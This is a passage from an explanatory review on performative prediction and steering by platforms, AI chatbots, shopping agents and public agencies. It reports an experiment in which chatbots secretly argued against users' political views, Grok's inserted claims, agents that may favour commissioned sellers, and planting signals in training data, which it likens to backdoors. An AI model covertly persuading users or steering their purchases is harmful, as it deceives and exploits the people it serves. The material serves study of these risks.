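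Showing that the marketplace steered shoppers requires comparing its actual rule for choosing defaults with another rule it could use, such as the lowest price including delivery. Even a clear difference would not prove that shoppers lost out, because the more expensive seller might deliver sooner or accept returns more readily. If the kettles are identical, the $270 is a transfer from shoppers to sellers and the marketplace, which harms shoppers but does not necessarily lower total welfare. Steering shoppers to a kettle that soon breaks would harm them and also lower total welfare. Proof that the marketplace acted knowingly would have to come from its own records, such as a test in which staff saw shoppers paying more for the same thing and kept the new default.

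### Covert and open persuasion by chatbots

Chatbots can influence people by arguing with them as well as by choosing what they see. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But in such experiments, researchers arrange the conversation and tell the chatbot to persuade. A company that wanted to shift its users' politics would have to do it in conversations users had started for other reasons.

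Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this situation. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly divided 3,160 of the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

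The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When the researchers treated one question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate has a confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7, so it is compatible with no effect.

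One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot had few chances to argue. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the treated users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who heard the argument because of the experiment, which is still a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

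The covert arguments were also shorter, with sentences mentioning basic income totaling a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open conversation. Timing probably widened the gap too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some people in the covert group had heard the argument weeks before. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14. That figure is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign who had a recent opening.

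A side experiment suggests that secrecy was not the obstacle. Before the main test, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, and secretly instructed some of the chatbots to present it favourably. This shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden instructions can therefore shift opinion when the user is already talking about the subject.

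The result for basic income is a poor guide to how much a chatbot that secretly favoured a sponsor could influence what people buy. Few people ask a chatbot how to vote; in a week of September 2026, such requests made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. But somebody who asks which kettle to buy wants a recommendation, so the chatbot would not have to wait for the subject to come up.

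Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it as much as the control group did and used it about as often during the experiment. A company might have a larger effect by arguing more forcefully, training the model itself to persuade, or feeding it slanted sources. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could look for such changes by regularly asking chatbots the same questions.

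All of this concerns what a chatbot's owner could do. In a documented case from May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode shows that a chatbot's political output can change abruptly for a large audience, but it isn't evidence that users changed their minds, and nobody can tell from the answers alone who made the change or why. People noticed Grok's claims at once because they were so out of place, whereas the covert arguments about basic income were meant to go unnoticed.

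### When an agent does the buying

A personal agent that makes purchases can steer what its user buys without persuading them. Suppose the 100 shoppers in the earlier example each tell an agent to buy that kettle. An agent that reads every offer and picks the cheapest would choose the $30 one every time, so the marketplace's default would no longer steer the 90 people who used to press the main button. But the agent's operator would gain that power, and if users never checked, it could switch all 100 purchases to the more expensive seller.

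AI agents that shop for people can protect them from steering by shops while exposing them to steering by the firm that runs the agent. The danger is greatest when the same firm runs both the shop and the agent, or when sellers pay the agent's operator for sales. Users would also be less likely to notice an agent's steering than a chatbot's, because a chatbot argues in words they can read, while an agent's purchase may leave only a receipt that doesn't show the offers it passed over.

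An investigator could still test for steering by giving an agent the same shopping task many times and changing only which seller pays a commission. If purchases follow the commission, the agent is steering its users. To learn whether the firm intended this, the investigator would need to know how it instructed and trained the agent, since an agent rewarded for revenue could learn to favour commissions without being told to.

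### What internal evidence establishes about intent

Platforms' own tests and published code are the best guide to their aims. According to Milli and colleagues, internal A/B tests at Twitter showed that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological one did, so the company knew that its algorithm held people's attention. Code that it released in 2023 shows that it built the algorithm to rank tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement. Outside researchers found in their own survey that users disliked the political tweets, but the tests and code don't show that Twitter knew this.

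There is better evidence that platforms in general knew engagement was an imperfect guide to what people want. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop with 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms already asked users about individual posts and used the answers in ranking, and that this could help keep users. These firms had an alternative signal and some commercial reason to use it, but engagement still dominated their rankings. One explanation is that people answer surveys far less often than they click, which makes the answers harder to predict.

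Some platforms also had warnings of harm. Lerman cites internal research suggesting that many users felt worse about themselves after using social media. Such research gives a firm reason to investigate, but users' reports of feeling worse do not establish that the ranking was the cause. Expert testers also warned OpenAI before it released the flattering GPT-4o update, but the update had done well in an A/B test and OpenAI quickly withdrew it, which looks more like misjudgment than a plan to exploit users.

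To prove that a firm knowingly steered users against their interests, a court or regulator would need records showing that staff had seen the harm, knew of a less harmful system they could deploy, and kept the existing one. The Twitter tests, the workshop and the internal research each provide part of this evidence, but they come from different settings and together do not prove the claim against any one firm.

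## Steering by public agencies

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the option of leaving limits a firm's power, since a shopper who distrusts a marketplace can buy elsewhere. An agency that can compel people faces no such limit. Someone in immigration custody, for example, cannot choose another agency to decide on their release.

An agency also nominally serves the public. The law may require it to detain only dangerous people, or to pay benefits to everyone who qualifies. In practice it may seek a bigger budget or higher enforcement figures, try to meet a target, or follow a politician's instructions, and it can steer people to serve those interests as a firm does for profit. But voters elect governments partly to change what agencies do, so a political decision to alter a system counts as misaligned steering only if it lowers social welfare.

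Agencies often leave better evidence of their decisions than firms do, because courts and freedom-of-information laws can force them to hand over records.

### The immigration tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) must detain some of the people it arrests, such as those with certain convictions. It may release others while their deportation cases proceed, and regulations require officers to decide case by case whether a person is dangerous or likely to abscond. In January 2013 ICE's parent department, Homeland Security, introduced a nationwide computer program, the Risk Classification Assessment, to guide this decision.

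The program rated each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It then recommended release, detention with the option of bond (a deposit to secure the person's return), detention without bond, or a decision by a supervisor. A supervisor could override any recommendation. Scholars and advocates for immigrants hoped the tool would reduce detention.

Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, used ICE's records to reconstruct how its risk-scoring tool changed. In February 2015, under President Obama, the department removed the tool's option to recommend bond and changed the scoring so that people who had recently entered the country could no longer be rated a low flight risk. In June 2017, under President Trump, it removed the option to recommend release. After that, the tool could only recommend detention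 without bond or leave the decision to a supervisor.

Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention* quotes the department as saying it made the second change to align the tool with an executive order. The order called for an end to releasing people while they awaited deportation proceedings.

Pressure also came from ICE's own staff. ICE judged the tool by how often supervisors overrode it, so its designers could improve its measured performance by making it agree with supervisors. In New York, supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations for people rated a low risk to the public in February 2017, and almost 40% by May. The department removed the release recommendation in June, and overrides quickly fell. By ICE's measure the tool now worked better, although it no longer distinguished people officers should release from those they should detain.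 This feedback loop fitted the tool to officers' preferences without using any information about who absconded. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, published the scoring method for the first time and concluded that political preferences drove it.

The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued ICE's New York office in February 2020. Their evidence included the office's decisions about people the tool had rated low on both risks.

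| Final decision | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 (874 cases) | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 (322 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 40% | 3% |
| Bond set | 7% | 1% |
| Detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. It pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with convictions or pending charges. Judge Hellerstein answered in *Velesaca v. Wolf* that this share could explain a sudden change around 2017 only if it had risen sharply then, which ICE did not claim. In March 2020 he ordered the office to apply standards no stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017.

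These figures do not isolate the tool's effect. Supervisors had begun to reject its release recommendations months before the department removed them, so the June 2017 change partly confirmed what they were already doing. The 2015 change may have mattered more. The New York office set bond in 1,111 of 5,159 cases in 2013 but in only one of 1,525 in 2016, although supervisors could still have set it. However, the government announced new enforcement priorities shortly before the 2015 change, which could have influenced supervisors directly.

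Events after the court order also suggest that the tool was only part of the cause. ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* reports that the plaintiffs soon complained that ICE was still using the altered version. In a settlement in March 2022, ICE agreed to consider release in every case the settlement covered. Yet according to Newsday, from then until February 2025, mostly under President Biden, the New York office released people in 0.8% of cases and set bond in 0.4%. In 2025 Hellerstein found that the office had made no meaningful changes and ordered it to comply.

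ICE now argues that a 30-year-old law lets it hold anyone who crossed the border illegally, even years ago, without a bond hearing. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that more than 500 federal judges have ruled against the administration in some 20,000 cases about this policy. The Supreme Court agreed on 1 October 2026 to decide whether the policy is legal (Roll Call, *Trump’s immigration detention policy to face justices*, 2026). If the government wins, it will be able to detain these people however low their individual risk.

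### Pasco County's list of predicted offenders

In Pasco County, Florida, Sheriff Chris Nocco took office in 2011 and introduced a programme to identify people likely to commit crimes. The *Tampa Bay Times* investigated it in *Targeted* (2020), a series by Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi. The sheriff's office gave people points for being arrested, even if prosecutors later dropped the charges, and for being suspected of a crime. It also raised the scores of people who appeared in at least five police reports, even as witnesses or victims. Analysts then chose targets from the highest scorers.

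Deputies visited the targets repeatedly, often without a warrant or evidence of a particular crime. A former deputy said the instructions were to make people's lives miserable "until they move or sue." The newspaper found that deputies had targeted nearly 1,000 people in five years, about a tenth of them under 18. Deputies went to one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in about four months. Some families received fines for overgrown grass or missing house numbers.

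Pasco's deputies could create the same loop with individuals that Ensign and colleagues modelled with districts. A deputy who often visited a target had more chances to make an arrest, and an arrest added points that helped keep the person on the list. The score could therefore appear to predict offending even if the target behaved no worse than a neighbour nobody was checking.

Visits might also deter crime, which would make the predictions self-negating. The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in property crime, but the newspaper found similar falls in the largest neighbouring police jurisdictions, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. Other differences between the areas may have affected this comparison, but it gives no sign that the programme worked.

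Four residents sued in 2021 with help from the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm. The sheriff's office stopped the programme, which had run for about a decade. In a December 2024 settlement, the office admitted that its checks had violated residents' constitutional rights, paid $105,000 and agreed not to restart it.

### Can a risk score help produce a crime?

Courts in the United States use risk scores when they decide whether to hold defendants before trial and how to sentence them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, argue that such a score can help cause the reoffending it predicts. In their fictional example, a tool rates Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record who was arrested on a drug charge, as high risk. The judge therefore rules out probation and sends him to prison, where he joins a gang for protection. Soon after his release, he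 kills a man who owes the gang money. Anyone who checks the tool's accuracy will count its prediction as correct.

The same process can make an irrelevant trait predictive. Suppose that 30% of a group of defendants would reoffend on probation and 40% after prison, whether or not they have a certain trait. Judges wrongly believe that defendants with the trait are more dangerous, so they imprison them and give the others probation. The recorded reoffending rates will then be 40% with the trait and 30% without it. A tool trained on these records will use the trait to predict reoffending. If judges follow the tool, they will keep imprisoning people with the trait, and the new records will match the tool's predictions. Comparing defendants who received the same sentence would reveal the mistake, but only if judges had given probation to some defendants with the trait.

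The argument holds only if scores affect sentences and imprisonment increases reoffending. As evidence that scores affect sentences, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite the case of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. The judge gave the risk assessment as one of the reasons for refusing Loomis probation, but later said that the sentence would have been the same without it. They reply that the judge should have asked whether the sentence would have been the same if the score had been different. Measuring performative power requires the same comparison. The case is good evidence that a score contributed to one decision, and some states list risk assessment in their sentencing guidelines, but neither fact shows how many sentences scores change.

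Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies that found more reoffending among people who went to prison than among similar people who did not, but the wider evidence is less consistent. *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism* (Loeffler and Nagin, 2022), a review, found that most studies of prison sentences detect little effect on reoffending, and that some find a reduction where prisons emphasise rehabilitation. Most studies of detention before trial, however, find that it increases later offending. The argument is therefore stronger for bail than for sentencing, although detention also prevents people from offending in the community while it lasts.

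Nobody has shown the whole sequence. Doing so would require finding defendants whom courts detained because of their scores and who then offended because of the detention. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer a proof of concept and do not claim that this happened to any real defendant. They don't conclude that courts should abandon scores, because a judge's private hunch can be self-fulfilling too and is harder to examine. They want "explainability-in-context", which means that developers explain how a tool affects the institutions and people around it.

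### Welfare systems that drift towards control

The immigration tool began partly as a way to limit detention but ended up recommending it. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, asks whether state and county welfare systems tend to change in the same direction. On this account, the main sign of a system's purpose is whom its false alarms harm. A county that wrongly predicts a family will become homeless wastes money on help, whereas if a state wrongly flags a claimant for fraud, the claimant may lose benefits and face a penalty.

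Dedyaev used process tracing, which tests a causal explanation against the documented order of events in each case. The study covers six systems at 14 points in time and scores each on six features, including the quality of appeals, the role of human reviewers and the figures the agency uses to show success. It draws on 52 documents, such as court records, audits and budget reports.

Michigan's MiDAS system is the clearest example of the drift. The state presented it as a way to deliver unemployment benefits quickly, but from 2013 it automatically accused roughly 40,000 people of fraud. This began with one administrative decision, but undoing it took a legal settlement and new legislation in 2017, a state supreme court ruling in 2022 and a $20 million settlement in 2024. In New York, a fraud detection system introduced as an emergency measure in 2020 became permanent. The state's labor department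 said it had prevented more than $36 billion of fraud, but could not document the figure when auditors asked.

Dedyaev's explanation is that agencies can easily count the fraud they detect and the money they save, and can use these figures in the next budget, but find it harder to count the crises they prevent. Ordinary political pressure therefore favours control, and agencies usually return to support only when a court, a legislature or a scandal forces them to.

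The exception is Los Angeles County, which predicts who is likely to become homeless and offers them help. Budgets were tight, homelessness was a political issue and the county had combined data from several agencies, so the conditions for drift were present. But the county bears the cost of false alarms, and a low score takes away nothing a person is entitled to. The county also had the programme evaluated independently, and an affiliated research laboratory measures how much homelessness the programme prevents, which gives officials a success to report. Washington state's legislature strengthened support for young people leaving foster care through two ordinary laws, in 2018 and 2022, the second of which added funding.

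The study is better evidence that such drift can happen than that it usually does. Dedyaev chose the cases to illustrate parts of the proposed mechanism and scored them alone. Conflicts also leave more documents than quiet improvements do. The conditions that seem to block drift occurred together in Los Angeles, so that one case cannot show which of them mattered. The main experimental results there are also still unpublished. Washington's inexpensive reforms suggest that changing direction need not be as hard as it was in Michigan.

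### Accurate warnings with no clear effect

A prediction can also be accurate without giving an agency much power over the outcome. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts years in advance how likely students are to miss graduating on time, so that schools can help those who need it. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues analysed nearly ten years of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023).

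The system ranked students accurately by risk. To test whether its warnings helped, the researchers compared students who scored just above or just below the cut-off for a higher-risk label, the same method as in the study of search ads. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out that they had no effect.

The finding applies only to the system as Wisconsin's schools used it, and only to students near the cut-offs. A label has no effect unless a school responds to it, so the same prediction might have a large effect if the student also got a tutor. As with the hospital readmission scores, more effective warnings would have made the predictions look less accurate.

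Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. Dropping out depended so heavily on students' schools and districts that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools instead of individual students. Suppose 40% of students at one school fail to graduate and 5% at another. Helping everyone at the first school would reach most of those at risk, without telling teachers to expect a particular child to fail.

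### When a forecast is meant to be wrong

Health officials often publish epidemic forecasts hoping that people will prevent them from coming true. On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the disease. A week later, the government ordered a lockdown.

Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that the model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and people's own behaviour. Its influence is hard to measure because ministers and the public could also see hospitals filling up in Italy. More generally, Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that an epidemic model can succeed by predicting the course of an epidemic or by helping to change it, and that changing the course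 can make the model's prediction wrong.

The Imperial figure was a conditional forecast of deaths without a response, so the lower toll that followed did not prove it right or wrong. If the true figure without a response had been 200,000, the lockdown would have hidden the error. People therefore have to judge a conditional forecast largely by what they can check beforehand, such as its assumptions, its data and how the model performed elsewhere.

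Using a forecast to change behaviour is legitimate only if the forecaster is open about the aim and honest about the forecast. Someone who reads that an epidemic will spread unless people stay at home knows what the forecaster wants and can disagree. A shopper can't do this when a marketplace quietly changes the default seller. Officials who privately expect 100,000 deaths but announce 500,000 may save lives by persuading more people to stay at home, but the public would then be weighing the burdens of staying at home against a danger that officials had exaggerated. If people found out, they might also ignore the next warning, when an accurate forecast could save more lives than the exaggeration did.

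A further test is van Basshuysen's principle that a forecast's influence should not exceed the quality of the science behind it. A rough model may justify advising people to wash their hands but not closing schools for months, unless waiting for better evidence would be more dangerous.

An honest public forecast does not make every response to it legitimate. If a government orders a lockdown, people have to obey whether or not they believe the model, so the government needs legal authority and good reasons for the order itself. ICE likewise needs both to detain someone whom its own tool has rated a low risk.

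## Responsibility for steering and ways to contest it

Voters and courts can ask a government to justify a lockdown because someone decided to order it. It is harder to find anyone who will answer for a loan default that a credit score helped cause. The analysts who built the score meant only to estimate risk, and the loan officer who set the interest rate meant only to account for it. Nobody wanted the default, and when it happens, it makes the score look correct.

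### What is wrong with predictions that come true

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens ask what is wrong with self-fulfilling predictions besides the harm some of them do. Harm cannot be the whole answer, because the results are sometimes good. In a school experiment described in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, would soon make remarkable progress. Eight months later, those pupils' IQ scores had risen more than their classmates'.

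King and Mertens trace the fault to what they call a process mistake, in which people treat something they influence as independent of their own activity. Lenders make this mistake if they treat risk as a fact about the borrower alone, when the interest rate also contributes to it. The mistake is easier to make when one team predicts and another acts on the predictions, as some business advice recommends. If someone later asks about a default, the analysts can reply that they only predicted it, and the loan officers that they only relied on the prediction.

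Most prediction errors eventually come to light because the predictions turn out wrong, but an error can stay hidden when acting on the predictions makes them appear right. King and Mertens imagine three police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots that are random because of a software bug. The first sends extra officers to the hotspots, where they record extra crime, so the forecasts look accurate. The second only rotates officers through the hotspots to share out the hard work. The third keeps officers away to spare them stress. The second and third captains soon notice that the forecasts do not match the crime figures and can start looking for the fault, while the first has no reason to look.

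Checking the forecasts against the records then makes matters worse, because the first captain trusts the software more. This can happen even if nobody retrains the software. If the captain first believed the forecasts because they matched a prejudice about a neighbourhood, the records will seem to confirm the prejudice too.

Not every self-fulfilling prediction involves a mistake. Doctors who withdraw life support after a poor prognosis know that the patient will die, and they may be acting in the patient's interests. But the death makes it impossible to find out whether the prognosis was wrong. Such deaths, however many there are, are not evidence that the test behind the prognosis is reliable, and doctors who trust the test more because of them are making a process mistake.

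### Do unforeseen effects excuse an operator?

King and Mertens think it may not be entirely reasonable to demand a justification from people who did not realise they were influencing anything. They compare this to implicit bias, where people may not be fully accountable for a bias they are unaware of but can still work to become aware of it.

On this view, ignorance can reduce operators' blame for past effects, but they still have a duty to look for them. The more easily an operator could have found out, the less ignorance should reduce the blame. The first captain could have worked out that more officers would record more crime. Lenders also have little excuse, since legal scholars have published warnings that credit scores can cause the distress they predict. The cancer centre in van Amsterdam and colleagues' example has a better excuse at first, because its doctors may not have known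 that fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. It loses that excuse when survival falls below the model's prediction and it updates the model without asking why. Ignorance is an even weaker excuse for a platform that already runs A/B tests, because it could separate learning from steering at almost no extra expense.

An operator might also argue that the outcome would have happened anyway. King and Mertens reply that a careless bonfire is still the cause of a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started another. Suppose a high interest rate makes a borrower default in March, but the borrower would have lost a job and defaulted in April anyway. If the data include only whether the borrower defaulted that year, they are the same either way, so this case adds nothing to the lender's performative power. Low measured power therefore shows that other systems would have led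 to much the same outcomes, but the operator may still have helped cause them.

In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that performative systems place new responsibilities on developers, deployers, regulators and policymakers, and that researchers on algorithmic fairness have paid them little attention. King and Mertens' diagnosis suggests how to divide the work. Developers know where the training data came from, so they should find out whether earlier predictions had already shaped those data, and tell the deployer. Deployers know what their staff do with a score, so they should record each decision alongside the prediction that prompted it. Someone also has to be in charge of the whole process, or developers and deployers can keep blaming each other. Regulators can require the comparison when neither has a reason to make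 it.

Fybish and Susnjak describe two common views of how operators should respond to the effects of their predictions, and report Khosrowi's objections to both. One view is that operators should welcome useful effects. Khosrowi objects that this can let people's values shape a model until nobody trusts it. The other view is that operators should counteract every effect, which would lose benefits such as the follow-up calls that keep heart patients out of hospital.

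### Explanations, holdouts and a matrix

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's explainability-in-context is one of several methods proposed for finding these effects. An ordinary explanation of a bail or sentencing score lists the traits that raised it. Theirs would also describe what the score goes on to cause, as in their example of a defendant who joins a gang in prison. This would warn anyone checking the scoring tool's accuracy that the record includes the tool's own effects.

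Such an explanation does not show how large an effect is, and it can only include the routes somebody has thought of. The cancer centre could have sincerely explained that its model directs radiotherapy to the patients likely to live longest. That would have sounded reassuring but left out that the other patients gained more from the treatment.

An operator can detect unanticipated effects by keeping a random group of people outside the model's influence (a randomised holdout). King and Mertens agree that control groups would expose self-fulfilling predictions, but point out that people often need to act on predictions before anyone can run a careful study.

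A holdout measures the effect but doesn't show how it came about. A teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may set harder work, and the pupil learns more, or the teacher may mark the same essay more generously. Grades rise above the holdout group's in both cases. To tell which happened, the school would need a marker who had not seen the predictions. Like the feed experiments, a small holdout also misses effects that appear only when a system covers everyone.

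Fybish and Susnjak warn that holdouts raise serious ethical questions, especially in medicine. A hospital that leaves some high-risk patients without follow-up calls exposes them to a danger it thinks it could reduce. The objection is weaker when a model is used to take something away. At the cancer centre, the holdout patients would have kept their radiotherapy.

Fybish and Susnjak combine their scales for the strength and the impact of a model's effects into a matrix that helps operators decide how much oversight a system needs. They give an example of every combination.

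| Strength | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Earthquake aftershock forecasts | Forecasts of demand in shops | A trading model that exploits a market once |
| Medium | Personal music recommendations | Recommendations in online shops | Bail scores |
| High | Characters in computer games | Surge pricing | Credit scores |

When a system's performative effect is weak and its impact is low or medium, they advise operators to watch for outside changes in the data. When the effect is stronger but the impact is low, operators can safely automate retraining. For every high-impact system, they want people to redesign the model to avoid social harm, and they warn against automatic retraining. This last rule would cover a credit model that passes every accuracy check while causing defaults. The three zones leave out online shops and surge pricing, although they suggest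 a technical method for each.

Fybish and Susnjak admit that placing a system in the matrix is subjective. They rate music recommendations as low impact because only a listener's taste is at stake, but a musician whose income depends on those recommendations would disagree. An operator that rates its own system has a reason to choose the milder cell. The rating also depends on which outcome the model predicts. Fybish and Susnjak rate a hurricane forecast as having negligible performative impact because it cannot move the hurricane. A forecast of hurricane deaths would rate much higher, since people who read it might evacuate.

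### Why disclosure alone is weak

Telling people how the system works, as a remedy, assumes that the operator describes the system it actually uses. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* shows that an operator free to disclose one model and decide with another can always do at least as well as an honest one, because it can choose the same model for both. Under standard assumptions, it does strictly better whenever the best honest model is not performatively stable.

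The lender from earlier sections is in this position. Its best honest forecast was 100%, which drove defaults to 80% and gave a loss of 0.20. If it announces 100%, charges the matching interest rate and privately predicts 80%, the loss falls to 0.16. The borrowers are no better off, and the false forecast no longer makes the lender's own prediction less accurate.

Fear for its reputation may not stop an operator from doing this. In the study's pricing example, an airline advertises one fare on comparison sites and charges another on its own site. Suppose 100 − p people buy a ticket when the advertised fare is p dollars. An airline that charges the fare it advertises earns the most at $50, which brings in $2,500. If it advertises $40 and charges $60, it sells 60 tickets and brings in $3,600.

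Now suppose deception loses the airline goodwill worth $10 times the square of the gap between the two fares. A gap of $20 would cost $4,000, so the airline gives up that plan. But a gap of about $2.56 is still profitable, because a small gap loses almost no goodwill and brings in about $50 for each dollar of gap. A larger penalty would shrink the gap further without closing it. According to the study, people cannot easily walk away from credit, insurance or public services, so the penalty may be small where deception matters most.

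Honest disclosure can have side effects too. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, ran an online experiment with 566 people who played borrowers. An investor could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower, who would receive 30 and could return any amount. A machine-learning model used survey answers to predict whether each borrower would return more than 10. Borrowers chose a repayment for each possible prediction before learning which one they had received, so Bauer and Gill could compare how the same person would respond to a correct prediction and an incorrect one.

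Borrowers who were told nothing about a prediction returned 12.15 units on average. Those who learned that the investor had seen a favourable prediction returned 13.45. Those who learned that the investor had trusted them despite an unfavourable prediction returned only 9.13, so the investor lost money.

The effect came mainly from wrong scores. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to estimate who was inclined to repay generously. These people returned an average of 13.73 units without a score but 9.49 after an unfavourable one, which fell below the 10-unit line and made the false prediction true. Less generous people returned 9.41 units without a score and 12.46 after a favourable one. Scores that matched people's inclinations made no significant difference.

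Borrowers seem to respond to a score partly because they take it as a sign of what others expect. Those with an unfavourable score returned less even when they knew the investor had not seen it (10.45 units). They returned less still when the investor had seen it, perhaps because they assumed that an investor who trusted them anyway did not mind about repayment. The stakes were small, at 10 cents a unit, and nobody could appeal against a score, so the result may not carry over to real loans. But it suggests that operators should give people a way to correct a wrong score when they reveal it.

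People can also investigate an operator without relying on its disclosures. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom, who pooled records of 1.5 million trips. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, the drivers' pay fell, they waited longer for jobs, and Uber's share of fares rose. Pooling the records revealed a pattern that no single driver could have seen, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

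### Planting a signal in the data

The people who supply an operator's data can also try to change the system by coordinating what they supply, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group has to be to succeed. Its members add a shared signal to their data, such as an unusual phrase in a résumé or an invisible watermark in a video, and attach the label they want the system to learn. If this works, the system will give that label to anyone who uses the signal.

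Let α be the group's share of the population and ξ the share of ordinary records that already contain the signal. S is the chance that a randomly chosen person who adds the signal gets the desired label. If the operator's classifier makes the best possible use of its data, then

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α)ξ

With α = 1% and ξ = 0.1%, the subtracted term is 99 × 0.001 = 0.099, so the signal works at least 90% of the time.

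For example, suppose a platform trains on 100,000 résumés, and 1,000 freelancers add the phrase and the label to theirs. About 99 of the other 99,000 résumés contain the phrase by chance. For each kind of résumé, the classifier picks the label it has seen most often, so those 99 résumés can defeat the signal only where they match or outnumber the freelancers' résumés. Even if each one cancels out one freelancer's résumé, the signal fails for at most 99 kinds of résumé in every 1,000.

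The signal therefore has to be rare compared with the size of the group. If 1% of ordinary résumés contained the phrase, the same 1,000 freelancers would be guaranteed only a 1% success rate. Classifier errors also weaken the guarantee, and Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in 2024.

Experiments tested whether a group could influence a language model by altering its members' résumés. The model had to tag almost 30,000 freelancers' résumés with IT skills. Fewer than 100 altered résumés gave near-perfect success when members could change both the text and the tags, but a few hundred were needed when they could change only the text. Better-trained models were easier to influence because they picked up the signal in the altered résumés more reliably.

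### Playlists and delivery drivers

Fans could use a similar method to promote a musician. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used and trained it on a million Spotify playlists. They simulated fans who each added one new song to a playlist. Very small groups achieved nothing by placing the song at random. Placing it right after the rarest song in each playlist worked far better, because the training data had few other examples of what should follow that song.

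With this method, a group with 0.02% of the playlists got the song recommended for about 0.46% of other playlists, 23 times the group's share. In the best case, the song received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that was equally common in the training data. Fans would need to know which songs are rare, but public stream counts were a good enough guide for larger groups. Other recommendations changed little, and no particular artist lost out. The researchers tested the method on stored data, so they couldn't tell whether listeners would have liked the song or how a platform would have responded.

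Delivery drivers have tried collective action against a system that seemed to follow a fixed rule. In 2019 two drivers for DoorDash, an American food delivery company, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They believed that when a driver declined an order, the company offered it to another driver for perhaps 25 cents more, so they urged drivers to decline any order that paid less than $7. The campaign's forum grew to 40,000 people, and members said that pay had risen, but BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that there was no reliable way to measure the campaign's effect.

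Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) modelled the campaign in *Decline Now*. An order might start at $3 and rise by 25 cents each time a driver declines it. If half the available drivers take part, the order pays only about 25 cents more on average, because someone outside the campaign soon accepts it. If nine-tenths take part, it pays about $1.83 more on average, but they deliver only about 17% of such orders. The drivers who keep accepting low pay get the rest.

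In Sigg and colleagues' model, the campaign always raises average earnings, but taking part does not pay off when drivers far outnumber orders. They suggest that drivers organise in shifts so that fewer compete at once. Their list of 30 documented cases also includes Uber drivers who logged off together, raised fares by creating an artificial shortage, and then logged back in to collect the higher fares.

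### Who else could use these methods?

The bound on S does not depend on whether a group's cause is fair. Skilled freelancers could plant a phrase to correct a model that overlooks them, and unqualified ones who learned the phrase could copy it to pass as skilled. The technique is closely related to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that a person who controls many playlists could use their method for private gain, and that stars could use it to widen their lead over unknown musicians.

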